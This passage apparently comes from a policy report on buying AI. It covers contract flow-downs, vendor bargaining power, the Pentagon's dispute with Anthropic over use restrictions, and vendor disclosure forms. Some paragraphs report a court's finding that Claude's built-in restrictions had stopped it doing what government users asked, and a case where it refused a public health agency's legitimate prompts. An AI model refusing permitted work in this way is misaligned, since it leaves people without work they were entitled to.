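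The findings about factory auditors do apply to AI assessors, because an assessor who wants a vendor to hire it again has the same reason to be lenient. Buyers could copy the Gujarat design by paying into a common fund for assessors, assigning them at random and rechecking some of their work. The lesson of Rana Plaza also applies, because an assessor who checks only the vendor's management will not discover what the chatbot tells patients.

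The biggest difference between clothing and AI supply chains is who holds the power. A clothing brand is usually larger than the factories it buys from, so its code passes from a strong company to weaker ones. In AI, terms often have to pass from a weaker company to a stronger one, because the buyer deals with a small application vendor that depends on a model developer many times the vendor's size.

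### A 200-person company in the middle

A flow-down relies on each company in a chain of contracts passing the buyer's terms on to its own suppliers. If one company refuses the terms, the buyer usually has no claim against that company or any beyond it. The buyer also needs to know who is in the chain. The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that hospitals often can't see which AI components come from subcontractors, offshore developers or open-source projects.

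The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool uses another company's model, which the seller accesses under a click-through agreement that it could not negotiate.

Suppose the tool summarises veterans' medical files, and the VA requires it to flag any missing records. The company can do a lot to meet this requirement alone, by adding an instruction to the system prompt and writing ordinary code that lists the years without records above the summary. But it can't change the model's tendency to fill gaps with plausible guesses, or stop the developer from releasing an update that does so more often.

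So the company asks the developer to accept the VA's term. The developer offers the same terms of service to every customer who clicks "accept", and they contain no promise about missing records. If the company signs the VA's contract anyway, it guarantees behaviour that depends partly on the developer, without a matching guarantee from the developer.

GSA tried to address this in its June 2026 draft clause for federal contracts. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, describe four flow-down clauses, one each for developers, operators, integrators and service providers. A contractor could instead have each of these companies attest that it had met the requirements. Either way, the contractor would have to tell the government about any breach within 72 hours of learning of it.

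Letson and colleagues call attestation a practical alternative in some circumstances, though it relies heavily on the accuracy of other companies' statements. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argue that neither route is practicable, because major developers do not negotiate their terms or write attestations for individual customers' contracts. The coalition represents contractors, who would benefit from lighter duties, but its account matches the click-through agreement in the VA example. Attestation is more realistic with a smaller supplier, such as a firm the company hires to fine-tune a model.

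Requiring notice of changes has the same problem. Under the June draft, a contractor had to give 30 days' notice before replacing or materially changing a model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement replies that a contractor can't compel the developer to warn it, and may not learn of a change unless the developer publishes release notes. The contractor would then be in breach for not reporting a change it didn't know about.

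The legal risk stays with the small company. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for federal payment can owe three times the government's losses plus a penalty for each claim, and whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf. Baker Botts, writing about the March draft, warned that a whistleblower would sue the company with the contract, "not the one controlling the technology". An honest mistake does not create liability, but a company that certifies a developer's compliance without a way to check it may struggle to show that its mistake was honest.

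### Models with no supplier behind them

The company could avoid the click-through agreement by running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. But the model's developer would then have no contract with the company or the VA that could include the term. The developer may never learn that the company has downloaded the weights, receives no payment, and normally offers them under a licence that disclaims any warranty. PSC, the contractors' trade group, told GSA that the draft's flow-down duties were unworkable for such developers.

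However, the company may be better off when it comes to the model's behaviour. The downloaded weights stay the same until the company replaces them, so it can test the model thoroughly once and keep the version that passed. If it has the staff, it can also fine-tune the model on files with missing records. A flow-down is most useful against a supplier that can change the product later, which the developer of downloaded weights can't do. A clause requiring a developer's signature would exclude downloaded weights while allowing a hosted model that might change next week.

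### Promises that each company can keep

One of the coalition's three suggested remedies is to accept documents that developers already publish, such as security certifications, in place of terms passed down the supply chain. These documents are reasonable evidence about data protection, but a security certification does not show whether a model invents a patient's medical history.

Another is a safe harbour, which would protect a contractor from liability when a developer's refusal to cooperate causes the breach. Contractors need some protection of this kind, but the coalition's wording would cover any requirement in the clause, so a contractor could choose an uncooperative developer and avoid liability when the model misbehaved. A narrower version would protect the contractor only if it had tested the product, reported the result and done what it could with prompts, filters and ordinary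 code.

The coalition's best suggestion is for GSA to negotiate with the major developers itself and publish a list of those that have accepted the government's terms. That could replace hundreds of hopeless requests from small companies. GSA could ask for 30 days' notice of model changes and continued access to old versions. A developer can provide both without guaranteeing how a model will answer. A small vendor that sells to hospitals would also benefit if the developer extended those terms to all its customers.

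Until then, the VA can ask the 200-person company for promises that need nobody else's consent. The company can agree to run the VA's test on missing records every week, report the results, and switch to another model within a set time if the tool fails. It would have to keep a second model tested and ready, and the VA should expect the price to include that cost.

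## Bargaining power between buyers and AI vendors

Leverage depends on what each side loses if they fail to agree. A 200-person application vendor that can't afford to lose the Department of Veterans Affairs as a customer will probably agree to weekly tests and a backup model. A school district that asks OpenAI for the same promises will probably be offered only the standard terms. A buyer with a lot of leverage over an application vendor may have almost none over the model developer.

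### What makes a vendor agree

Suppose a contract earns a vendor V dollars of profit a year, and meeting the buyer's demand would cost C dollars a year. The vendor guesses that if it refuses, the buyer will leave with probability q. The vendor should accept the demand if qV is greater than C.

For example, a hospital's chatbot contract might earn the vendor $200,000 a year. If the vendor thinks refusing a request from the hospital carries a 30% chance of losing the contract, refusing costs it $60,000 on average. It would therefore agree to add a line to the system prompt that costs $20,000 a year to maintain and retest, but not to keep a separately trained model running for $300,000.

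Good rival products raise q, especially if the vendor knows that the hospital has already tried one. Switching costs lower q, because the hospital would have to retrain staff, connect the new product to its records and repeat its tests. A larger order raises V.

A well-known customer is also worth more to a vendor than the fees it pays, because the vendor can name it to others. AllHere's founder allegedly gave investors a false customer list, which suggests how valuable such names are. A hospital can offer to act as a reference in exchange for a requirement on how the product behaves, and this requires little of the hospital.

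Hospitals also have data and clinical expertise that vendors want. Metnick and Rozier-Byrd, two lawyers at the firm Sheppard, argue in *Hospitals are fueling AI innovation, should they own a piece of it?* that these help make vendors' tools valuable and that hospitals should share in the gains. They advise hospitals to negotiate over data ownership, indemnities and liability if a model fails. A hospital could ask for limits on a chatbot's replies as part of the same bargain. But it would be trading away its patients' information, and the lawyers warn that patients have brought class actions over records disclosed to commercial partners. Clinicians' time is a better thing to offer. A hospital's emergency doctors could write and mark practice conversations for the vendor, which would struggle to buy such work, and the hospital wouldn't have to share any patient records.

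### Application vendors and model developers

The buyer's share of the vendor's revenue matters for two reasons, although it does not appear in the formula. First, a vendor that loses a fifth of its revenue still has to pay its engineers, so the loss may threaten the whole company. Second, when a demand would change a product that every customer uses, C includes the business the vendor might lose from its other customers.

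The second reason explains why buyers find it so hard to get model developers to change their products. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Fortune). At the 2026 rate, its annual revenue is about $68 billion. If a change to its main model drove away customers worth just 0.2% of that, Anthropic would lose about $136 million a year, which is more than all but a very few buyers pay.

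A customer's share of an AI vendor's revenue can fall quickly even if the customer does not cut its spending. The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic, signed in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million over two years. Spread evenly, it would have paid at most $25 million a quarter, or about 1.8% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.15% a year later. The share fell by more than nine-tenths because Anthropic's revenue grew.

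Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers worth over $100,000 a year each at the end of September, according to *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), a summary of the company's filing by the Chinese financial outlet Caijing. The filing also gave a net revenue retention of about 900%, which normally means that existing customers were spending nine times as much as a year earlier. A developer whose customers increase their spending that quickly has little reason to fear losing any one of them.

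Competition between developers still helps buyers, mostly on price. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts together reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. A developer can give one customer a discount without affecting the others, but changing a model's training affects every customer who uses it.

An application vendor usually depends far more on a single large buyer than a model developer such as Anthropic does. A hospital system that pays $10 million a year to a vendor with annual revenue of $50 million provides a fifth of that vendor's revenue. The same payment to Anthropic would provide about 0.015% of its revenue.

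A buyer with too much leverage over a small vendor risks winning terms that the vendor fails before it can meet. Los Angeles Unified was such a large customer for AllHere that it could have dictated almost any terms, but AllHere went bankrupt and could not have kept them.

### What hospitals and schools spend

Catholic systems are large enough to matter to hospital software vendors. The Catholic Health Association counts more than 600 Catholic hospitals in the United States and estimates that they care for about one in seven hospital patients. Community Catalyst, an advocacy group that criticises their limits on reproductive care, put their share of acute-care beds at about one in six in 2020. A chatbot vendor that refused every request based on the bishops' Ethical and Religious Directives (ERDs) would give up a sizeable part of its market. However, no single system has that share, and the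 directives do not require the systems to negotiate together.

School districts are much more fragmented. The United States has about 13,000, many of them small. Bend-La Pine pays $4 per student for MagicSchool, while American public schools spent an average of roughly $16,500 per pupil in 2023, according to the Census Bureau. The district could pay ten times as much for a better tutor with almost no effect on its budget, but it is still a minor customer for the vendor.

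Buyers' combined spending would matter little to a large developer such as Anthropic even if every dollar went directly to it, and in reality the application vendor would keep much of the money.

| Buyer | Spending a year | Share of $68 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Bend-La Pine Schools, for MagicSchool | $64,000 | 0.0001% |
| The Pentagon, at its contract's maximum | $100 million | 0.15% |
| All 49 million or so US public school pupils, at Bend's price | about $200 million | 0.3% |
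| 600 Catholic hospitals, at an illustrative $500,000 each | $300 million | 0.4% |

The same $200 million would transform MagicSchool or any of its competitors. Schools and hospitals should therefore direct their demands at application vendors and ask for things those vendors can deliver without the developer's help.

### Epic and the cost of leaving

Hospitals have a different problem with Epic, the medical records vendor, because replacing a records system is one of the most expensive things a hospital can do. Partners HealthCare in Boston, now Mass General Brigham, spent about $1.2 billion on its move to Epic in the 2010s. KLAS Research, which tracks health software, found that about 42% of American acute-care hospitals, with about 55% of the beds, used Epic's system at the end of 2024.

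No hospital will pay to replace Epic's records system just because it dislikes how Epic's chatbot, Emmie, answers questions about contraception. Epic knows this, so a threat to leave is not credible. A hospital can instead threaten to keep the records system but leave Emmie switched off. It can use a competitor's chatbot without changing its records system, as Atlantic Health did when it put K Health's PatientGPT inside MyChart, Epic's patient portal. This threat works only while Epic gives competitors adequate access to the portal and the records. A hospital should get a promise of this access when it signs or renews the main contract, because that is when it has the most to offer Epic.

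Epic can also bargain on its customers' behalf. It buys access to models for features that hundreds of hospitals use, so it is a much bigger customer to a model developer than any one hospital. If its customers jointly asked Epic to obtain six months' notice before a developer retires a model, Epic would have a reasonable chance of getting it. The notice would also help Epic, which has to retest Emmie after every model change.

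### Federal deals for a dollar

In August 2025 OpenAI offered each US federal agency a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. Anthropic followed within a week with a $1 offer to all three branches of government. Google then offered its Gemini models for 47 cents per agency, and in September xAI offered Grok for 42 cents. The General Services Administration (GSA) arranged these deals through OneGov, a programme in which it negotiates directly with technology companies for the whole government.

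At a price of $1, the usual contractual remedies stop working. If a chatbot keeps inventing regulations, the agency can withhold only a dollar, and a 5% service credit is worth five cents. Cancelling the contract would also cost the vendor almost no current revenue.

The vendor risks losing the business it hopes to get later. If a million federal employees kept using a chatbot at an illustrative $20 a month each, the vendor would earn $240 million a year. The agency can best use this leverage before its staff depend on the product, so it should settle the price and behavioural requirements for later years when it agrees to the free year. Otherwise the vendor can wait until thousands of people have built their work around its chatbot, and then present new terms.

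On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and their responses give some evidence of how dependent they had become after about six months. That day, GSA suspended Anthropic's models on a shared government platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, Anthropic's model. The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon, which had built Claude into military systems, allowed itself six months. General-purpose chatbots seem easy to drop while a rival is available for pennies, but much harder once a contractor has connected them to other systems.

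OneGov has since moved to longer discounts. Konkel (2026) reports in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* that a Maryland firm will offer discounts on licences and pilots until 30 September 2028. A longer discount gives an agency more time to compare products, but also to become dependent on one.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The hardest test so far of a buyer's power over a model developer came when the Department of Defense (which the administration now calls the Department of War) spent months trying to remove restrictions from Anthropic's terms. The department then used powers that no ordinary customer has.

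#### The contract and its two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic made a special version for them, Claude Gov, with looser terms than its commercial product. The terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The fullest account of the negotiations is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order also records that the government gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting while those limits were in force.

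The limits on the military's use of the model were purely contractual. Most behavioural requirements leave the buyer unsure whether the vendor is complying, but here Anthropic had to trust the buyer, because it could neither enforce the limits technically nor see how the model was used.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". During the talks Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar language added to all of the department's contracts for AI services. GSA's March draft would have extended the "all lawful uses" idea to civilian agencies.

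#### Why neither side gave way

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to act lawfully would not protect people enough. The company said that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

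The Pentagon held that elected and appointed officials decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, Anthropic had suggested in December that the department could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. A military commander would understandably find that intolerable. Michael also worried that Anthropic could change the model's behaviour. His doubts grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department the company did not object to that use.

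The Pentagon has the better argument on who should decide military policy. Few people would want a software company's terms of service to determine when the United States may use force. But a vendor that declines to sell for some purpose does not make that decision either, as long as the government can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

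#### The threat and what followed

At the same meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, he would bar the company from working with any agency and designate it a supply chain risk, which lets the department exclude a supplier's products. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

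Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day the president ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He made the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

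The government's leverage came from its influence over what other customers bought. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the $200 million contract.

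#### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal prohibited domestic mass surveillance and included a principle of human responsibility for the use of force. The wording OpenAI then published allowed use for all lawful purposes and barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added stronger language against intentional surveillance of Americans. xAI had reportedly accepted an all-lawful-uses standard for classified work a few days earlier.

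OpenAI's weapons limit looks similar to Anthropic's, but it depends partly on the Pentagon's policy. If the Pentagon relaxed that policy, the limit would weaken without any change to the contract. OpenAI also said it would keep its own technical safeguards running, which gives it some protection beyond the contract's wording. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater", though he was describing a rival's deal on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business.

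xAI had apparently agreed before Hegseth issued his ultimatum, so the timing does not suggest that the threat against Anthropic frightened it into agreeing. OpenAI may have gained more from Anthropic's removal than it feared losing from the same treatment.

#### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, so the company had to bring two cases. Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the law at issue in her case, which covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise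 subvert a system.

The government's evidence was thin. It took its reasons from a four-page memo, and it conceded during the case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic could not access a model it had already delivered. Lin pointed out that agencies were still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model, which is hard to reconcile with believing the company was a saboteur. She did not order the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California said the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

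On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached the opposite result on the second designation, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. This designation rested on a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that the law requires no bad motive, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

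Although Anthropic can't alter a delivered model, the majority reasoned that the department can't rely on models "trapped in amber", because the military will want new versions and Anthropic shapes each one through training. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court's concern that "overly constrained" models might shut down and cause important operations to fail.

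This is a serious worry about any hosted or regularly updated model, and hospitals share it. It applies to every developer, not only Anthropic, because each one trains its new versions and decides what they will refuse. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That description fits the models of the Pentagon's other suppliers equally well.

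Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the words near it in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and being designated a threat.

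The two courts also disagreed about the motive. Lin relied on the memo's complaints about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and on the two years in which the same limits had caused no alarm. The appeals court found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential. The memo supports both readings, since it lists the contract terms and the publicity among the factors that raised the risk. Michael's email of 4 March fits Lin's reading better, because the department would hardly have been close to signing a new contract with a supplier it thought might sabotage its weapons.

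#### The dispute since September

The appeals court's ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but they make a rehearing a realistic prospect.

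Lawyers at Blank Rome advise government contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. California, by contrast, has told its security chief to review such designations so that state agencies can keep buying. Anthropic lists the Pentagon among the risks in its share prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

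As a negotiation, the dispute went badly for both sides. The Pentagon persuaded Anthropic to drop most of its restrictions through ordinary talks, then made threats that no hospital or school could make but failed to remove the last two. It also lost a product that Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities". Anthropic kept those two restrictions and says that the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. Its revenue still grew twelvefold in a year, but nobody knows how much faster it would have grown without the designation, or what would have happened if Lin had not blocked the wider bans within a month.

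Anthropic treated C in the formula as nearly unlimited because it regarded the two limits as a matter of principle. A buyer can't overcome that with a bigger order, but it can ask early on which terms a developer will never change, and buy from someone else if the answer is unacceptable.

### What ordinary buyers win

Nobody appears to have surveyed hospitals or school districts about which behavioural requirements they asked for and which they obtained. The closest data are TermScout's figures on warranties in AI contracts. These are a better guide to what vendors offer than to what a determined customer can negotiate, because negotiated terms are usually confidential.

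Earlier negotiations over cloud computing give some guidance. *Negotiating Cloud Contracts*, by the legal scholars Kuan Hon, Christopher Millard and Ian Walden, draws on interviews with cloud providers and customers between 2010 and 2012. Providers generally started from standard terms and resisted changes, but large customers, particularly banks and governments, won some. The most negotiated terms included liability, service levels, privacy, the customer's right to leave with its data, and the provider's power to change the service unilaterally. Providers made concessions to customers whose regulators would not let them sign otherwise. A hospital that can cite a regulator's prohibition has a better argument for a change than one that merely prefers it, because the vendor can see that the hospital will otherwise have to refuse the deal.

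A Catholic hospital can use the ERDs in the same way, because its managers cannot waive them. A purchasing manager can truthfully tell a chatbot vendor that the ban on arranging sterilisations is not negotiable, which raises the vendor's estimate of q to nearly 100%.

The California order also records a small case in which a customer got a model to behave differently. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with the government and intermediary companies to make the model usable for the agency's work. The agency did not need to threaten anyone, because its purpose was obviously legitimate and Anthropic could make an exception for it without loosening the model's restrictions for everybody else.

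Anthropic built Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, but it would not do the same for one hospital. A developer will make a separate version when a class of customers needs roughly the same behaviour and will pay for it. Hospitals might qualify, but only if they can agree on what they want.

Buyers that want a more cautious product are in an easier position than the Centers for Disease Control, because an application vendor can usually make its product more cautious without the developer's cooperation.

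Public pressure has sometimes achieved more than bargaining. MagicSchool withdrew its character Raina while the Bend district was still defending it. The parents who complained had no contract with the company, but bad publicity about children threatened its future sales.

### Buying together

Buyers can increase their leverage by pooling their demands. The single hospital in the earlier example could not get a separately trained model because its $60,000 of leverage was less than the $300,000 cost. Ten such hospitals that make the same demand, and would leave together if refused, have $600,000 of leverage. The vendor still has to train only one extra model, so it should agree.

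Organisations that could do this already exist. Vizient, the largest American group purchasing organisation for health care, reports that its members buy more than $130 billion of goods and services a year through it or with its help. Premier, a competitor, reports more than $80 billion. Nearly all American hospitals belong to at least one such group. Most of that money goes on drugs, devices and supplies, but a vendor that wants to sell chatbots to hospitals can hardly ignore either group.

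Size alone has not always produced better deals. In 2002 the US General Accounting Office, a congressional watchdog, compared prices for pacemakers and safety needles in one metropolitan area. Hospitals that used a purchasing group's contract often paid more than hospitals that negotiated for themselves. The study was a small pilot and is now old, but it illustrates a weakness that remains. A vendor has no reason to offer its best terms to a group whose members are free to ignore the contract.

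Vendors also usually pay purchasing groups a fee, often up to 3% of what members buy, so a group earns more when members spend more on a chatbot, whether or not its answers are good. Members that want a behavioural requirement should write it into the solicitation and have their own clinicians decide whether bidders meet it.

Members also have to want the same thing. A Catholic hospital and a secular one can agree on how a chatbot should respond to chest pain, but not on what it should tell a woman who asks about having her tubes tied. The pool could negotiate a term on emergencies for everyone and require the vendor to support a separate system prompt for each hospital's rules. That would give the Catholic hospital what it needs without asking the other members to pay for it.

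#### Antitrust limits

Competitors that buy together can break antitrust law, which protects sellers from buyers' cartels as well as consumers from sellers' cartels. In 1996 the US antitrust agencies said they would not normally challenge joint purchasing in health care if the group accounted for less than 35% of total sales of the product in its market and the jointly bought products cost less than 20% of each competing member's revenue. The first condition limits a group's power to force down sellers' prices, and the second limits members' ability to use shared costs to fix their own prices. The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023, so buyers can no longer rely on it for protection, but its reasoning is still useful for assessing joint purchasing.

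A chatbot costs a hospital far less than 20% of its revenue. The 35% limit is harder to apply because it depends on how the market is defined. Hospitals buy a tiny fraction of all access to language models, but nearly all the patient chatbots that connect to hospital records. Catholic hospitals, with about one in six beds, would probably fall below 35% of that narrower market, but a pool that included most of Vizient's members might not.

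A promise to boycott carries the greater risk. If competing American hospitals copied the brands in the Bangladesh Accord and agreed not to buy from any vendor that rejected their term, the vendor could sue them for a collective refusal to deal. The hospitals would argue that they were protecting patients rather than suppressing prices. They might win, but few hospital lawyers would want to risk the lawsuit.

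A joint competition carries much less risk. The pool publishes its requirement, invites every vendor to bid, and awards a contract to one or more that meet it. Hospitals that join commit in advance to buying a stated number of licences under the contract, so vendors know how much they would gain by accepting the term. The hospitals remain free to buy other products, and none has promised to avoid any vendor. Public school districts have more freedom, since state laws generally authorise them to buy jointly. A hundred districts could run such a competition for the tutoring product that Bend had to buy alone.

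## What vendors disclose before a sale

Even when a hundred school districts invite bids for a tutoring product, nearly everything they know about each product comes from the company selling it. Vendors of AI products supply model cards, fact sheets, certificates and answers to security questionnaires. These documents usually cover what the product is for and how the vendor protects data, but they include much less about how often the product gives wrong answers.

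### The documents and who writes them

A model card is a short account of an AI model's intended uses, training data and test results. Large model developers also publish system cards, which can run to more than 100 pages and report safety test results, such as how often the model complies with harmful requests. The application vendor fills in a fact sheet, which describes the finished product.

Security documents are older and more standardised. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls over data. Health care buyers often also ask for HITRUST certification. IAPP's *10 questions to ask health tech AI vendors before signing* describes one version, a two-year validated assessment, as widely considered the gold standard. A product can pass either review without an assessor testing its answers to medical questions.

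| Document | Who writes it | What it covers about behaviour | Likely gap if the vendor uses another company's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model or system card | The model developer | Tests of the model, often including refusals and false statements | The vendor's system prompt, filters and data |
| Fact sheet | The application vendor | Intended use, known limits and sometimes accuracy | Training data and anything else the developer keeps private |
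| Security questionnaire | The buyer asks, the vendor answers | Usually nothing about replies | How the developer handles data it receives |
| Security report or certificate | An outside assessor | Nothing about replies | The developer's own systems, if the assessor left them out |

A clinic that buys from healow could read OpenAI's system card and healow's security report and still not know how the assistant answers patients. OpenAI tested its model without healow's instructions. Only healow can describe how the model behaves with those instructions, and it must have tested them together to do so.

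### The GovAI Coalition

In 2023 the city of San José, California, asked AI companies about privacy and data use, but they were hesitant to answer. Its staff learned that other governments had the same trouble. About 50 agencies met that November and formed the GovAI Coalition, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. In March 2024 the coalition published policy templates and a form for vendors, the *FactSheet for AI Systems*.

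The FactSheet has 23 open questions, several of them directly about behaviour. Vendors must describe the kinds of errors the product makes, including hallucinations, and the conditions that make them more likely. They must also report its current performance and say whether a customer can keep using the existing model after an update.

The form is weaker on the supply chain. It asks for a "general description" of the model, so a vendor can write "large language model" without naming the developer. It has no question about the system prompt or filters, although these are the parts an application vendor knows best.

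### What 39 vendors wrote

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025, some public and some restricted. By then the coalition had more than 600 public bodies as members. The researchers also interviewed nine people who worked for vendors and ten who worked for public agencies.

Two researchers separately scored each FactSheet, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, and settled disagreements by discussion. A response scored 1 if it contained little or no relevant information, 2 if it was partly informative and 3 if it was specific.

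Vendors scored best on describing what their products are for, with 16 of the 39 earning a 3. On training data, 22 scored 1 and ten scored 2. One vendor said it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another said it had used "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet", a description that would fit almost any language model.

The answers about performance were worse. No vendor earned a 3, and 21 reported no results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Vendors that gave numbers often described the test data only as internal or proprietary, and none had used a public dataset. One reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which is useful for a city to know but doesn't show whether the reports are accurate.

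The rubric is demanding. To score a 3 for performance, a vendor must disclose the test method, the results, who ran the tests and when it repeats them. A small company could fall short of that and still tell a buyer something useful, but the rubric's strictness doesn't explain why more than half of the vendors reported no results. These companies had chosen to take part in a transparency project, so vendors that didn't take part would probably have disclosed less.

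#### What public buyers did with the answers

Some agencies read the FactSheets much like brochures. A city finance specialist told the researchers that the programming didn't matter, only whether the product solved the problem. Others wanted to assess risk, found too little information to do so, and relied on SOC 2 reports or ISO certificates instead. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a form is complete.

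The FactSheets were most useful for starting a conversation. A city privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect answer because it trusted the city not to use the answer as a "gotcha". Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the form this way, and advise the coalition not to base any quality certification on it alone.

This advice is sensible for a city that employs a privacy specialist, but it is harder to follow in a formal competition, where the rules often restrict private conversations between officials and bidders. A conversation with one vendor also doesn't give the city a figure to compare with another vendor's.

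The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry where agencies look for products, so vendors use the same form to advertise and to admit faults. A company that lists its chatbot's worst mistakes may lose customers to one that writes "high accuracy".

### Purchases that skip the form

A city sees a vendor's fact sheet only if someone requests it. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven American cities, conducted between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in information technology or innovation departments, and all had some part in buying or overseeing technology. They described several ways AI reaches city staff without competitive bidding or a negotiated contract.

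Cities let employees spend up to a set amount on a city payment card without inviting bids, on the theory that expensive purchases carry the most risk. But AI products can be both cheap and risky. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. In another, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the vendor.

Donations can escape review too. Palantir, a data-analysis company, donated its predictive policing software to New Orleans. Cities also "piggyback" on another government's contract, often without renegotiating it.

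Updates also add AI to software that cities already use, as they do in hospitals and schools. Employees in several cities struggled to switch off new AI features in software they couldn't do without. One city stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker, but a city can replace a video-call service more easily than its office suite.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities through routes like these. They relied on interviews and did not count purchases, so the share is uncertain. Their sample leans towards large cities, and employees of the smaller cities were less likely to know of resources such as the FactSheet.

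Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review that can cover free and cheap tools. Its value depends on the reviewer's authority. One IT director refused a purchase after the vendor told her that basic performance information was "proprietary", because the review was mandatory under city policy and that answer was unacceptable. Reviewers in some other cities had no such power, and purchases went ahead although the vendors had not met the cities' standards.

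Officials also had trouble interpreting the answers they did get. A privacy manager asked how her department could know whether a reported accuracy figure was good. One team bought a chatbot without discussing hallucinations with the vendor.

### A severe error rate of one in 100,000

Hospitals have more clinical expertise than cities, but they can also buy software based on figures they haven't checked. Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. At least four Texas hospitals used the software, according to Fox's *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*.

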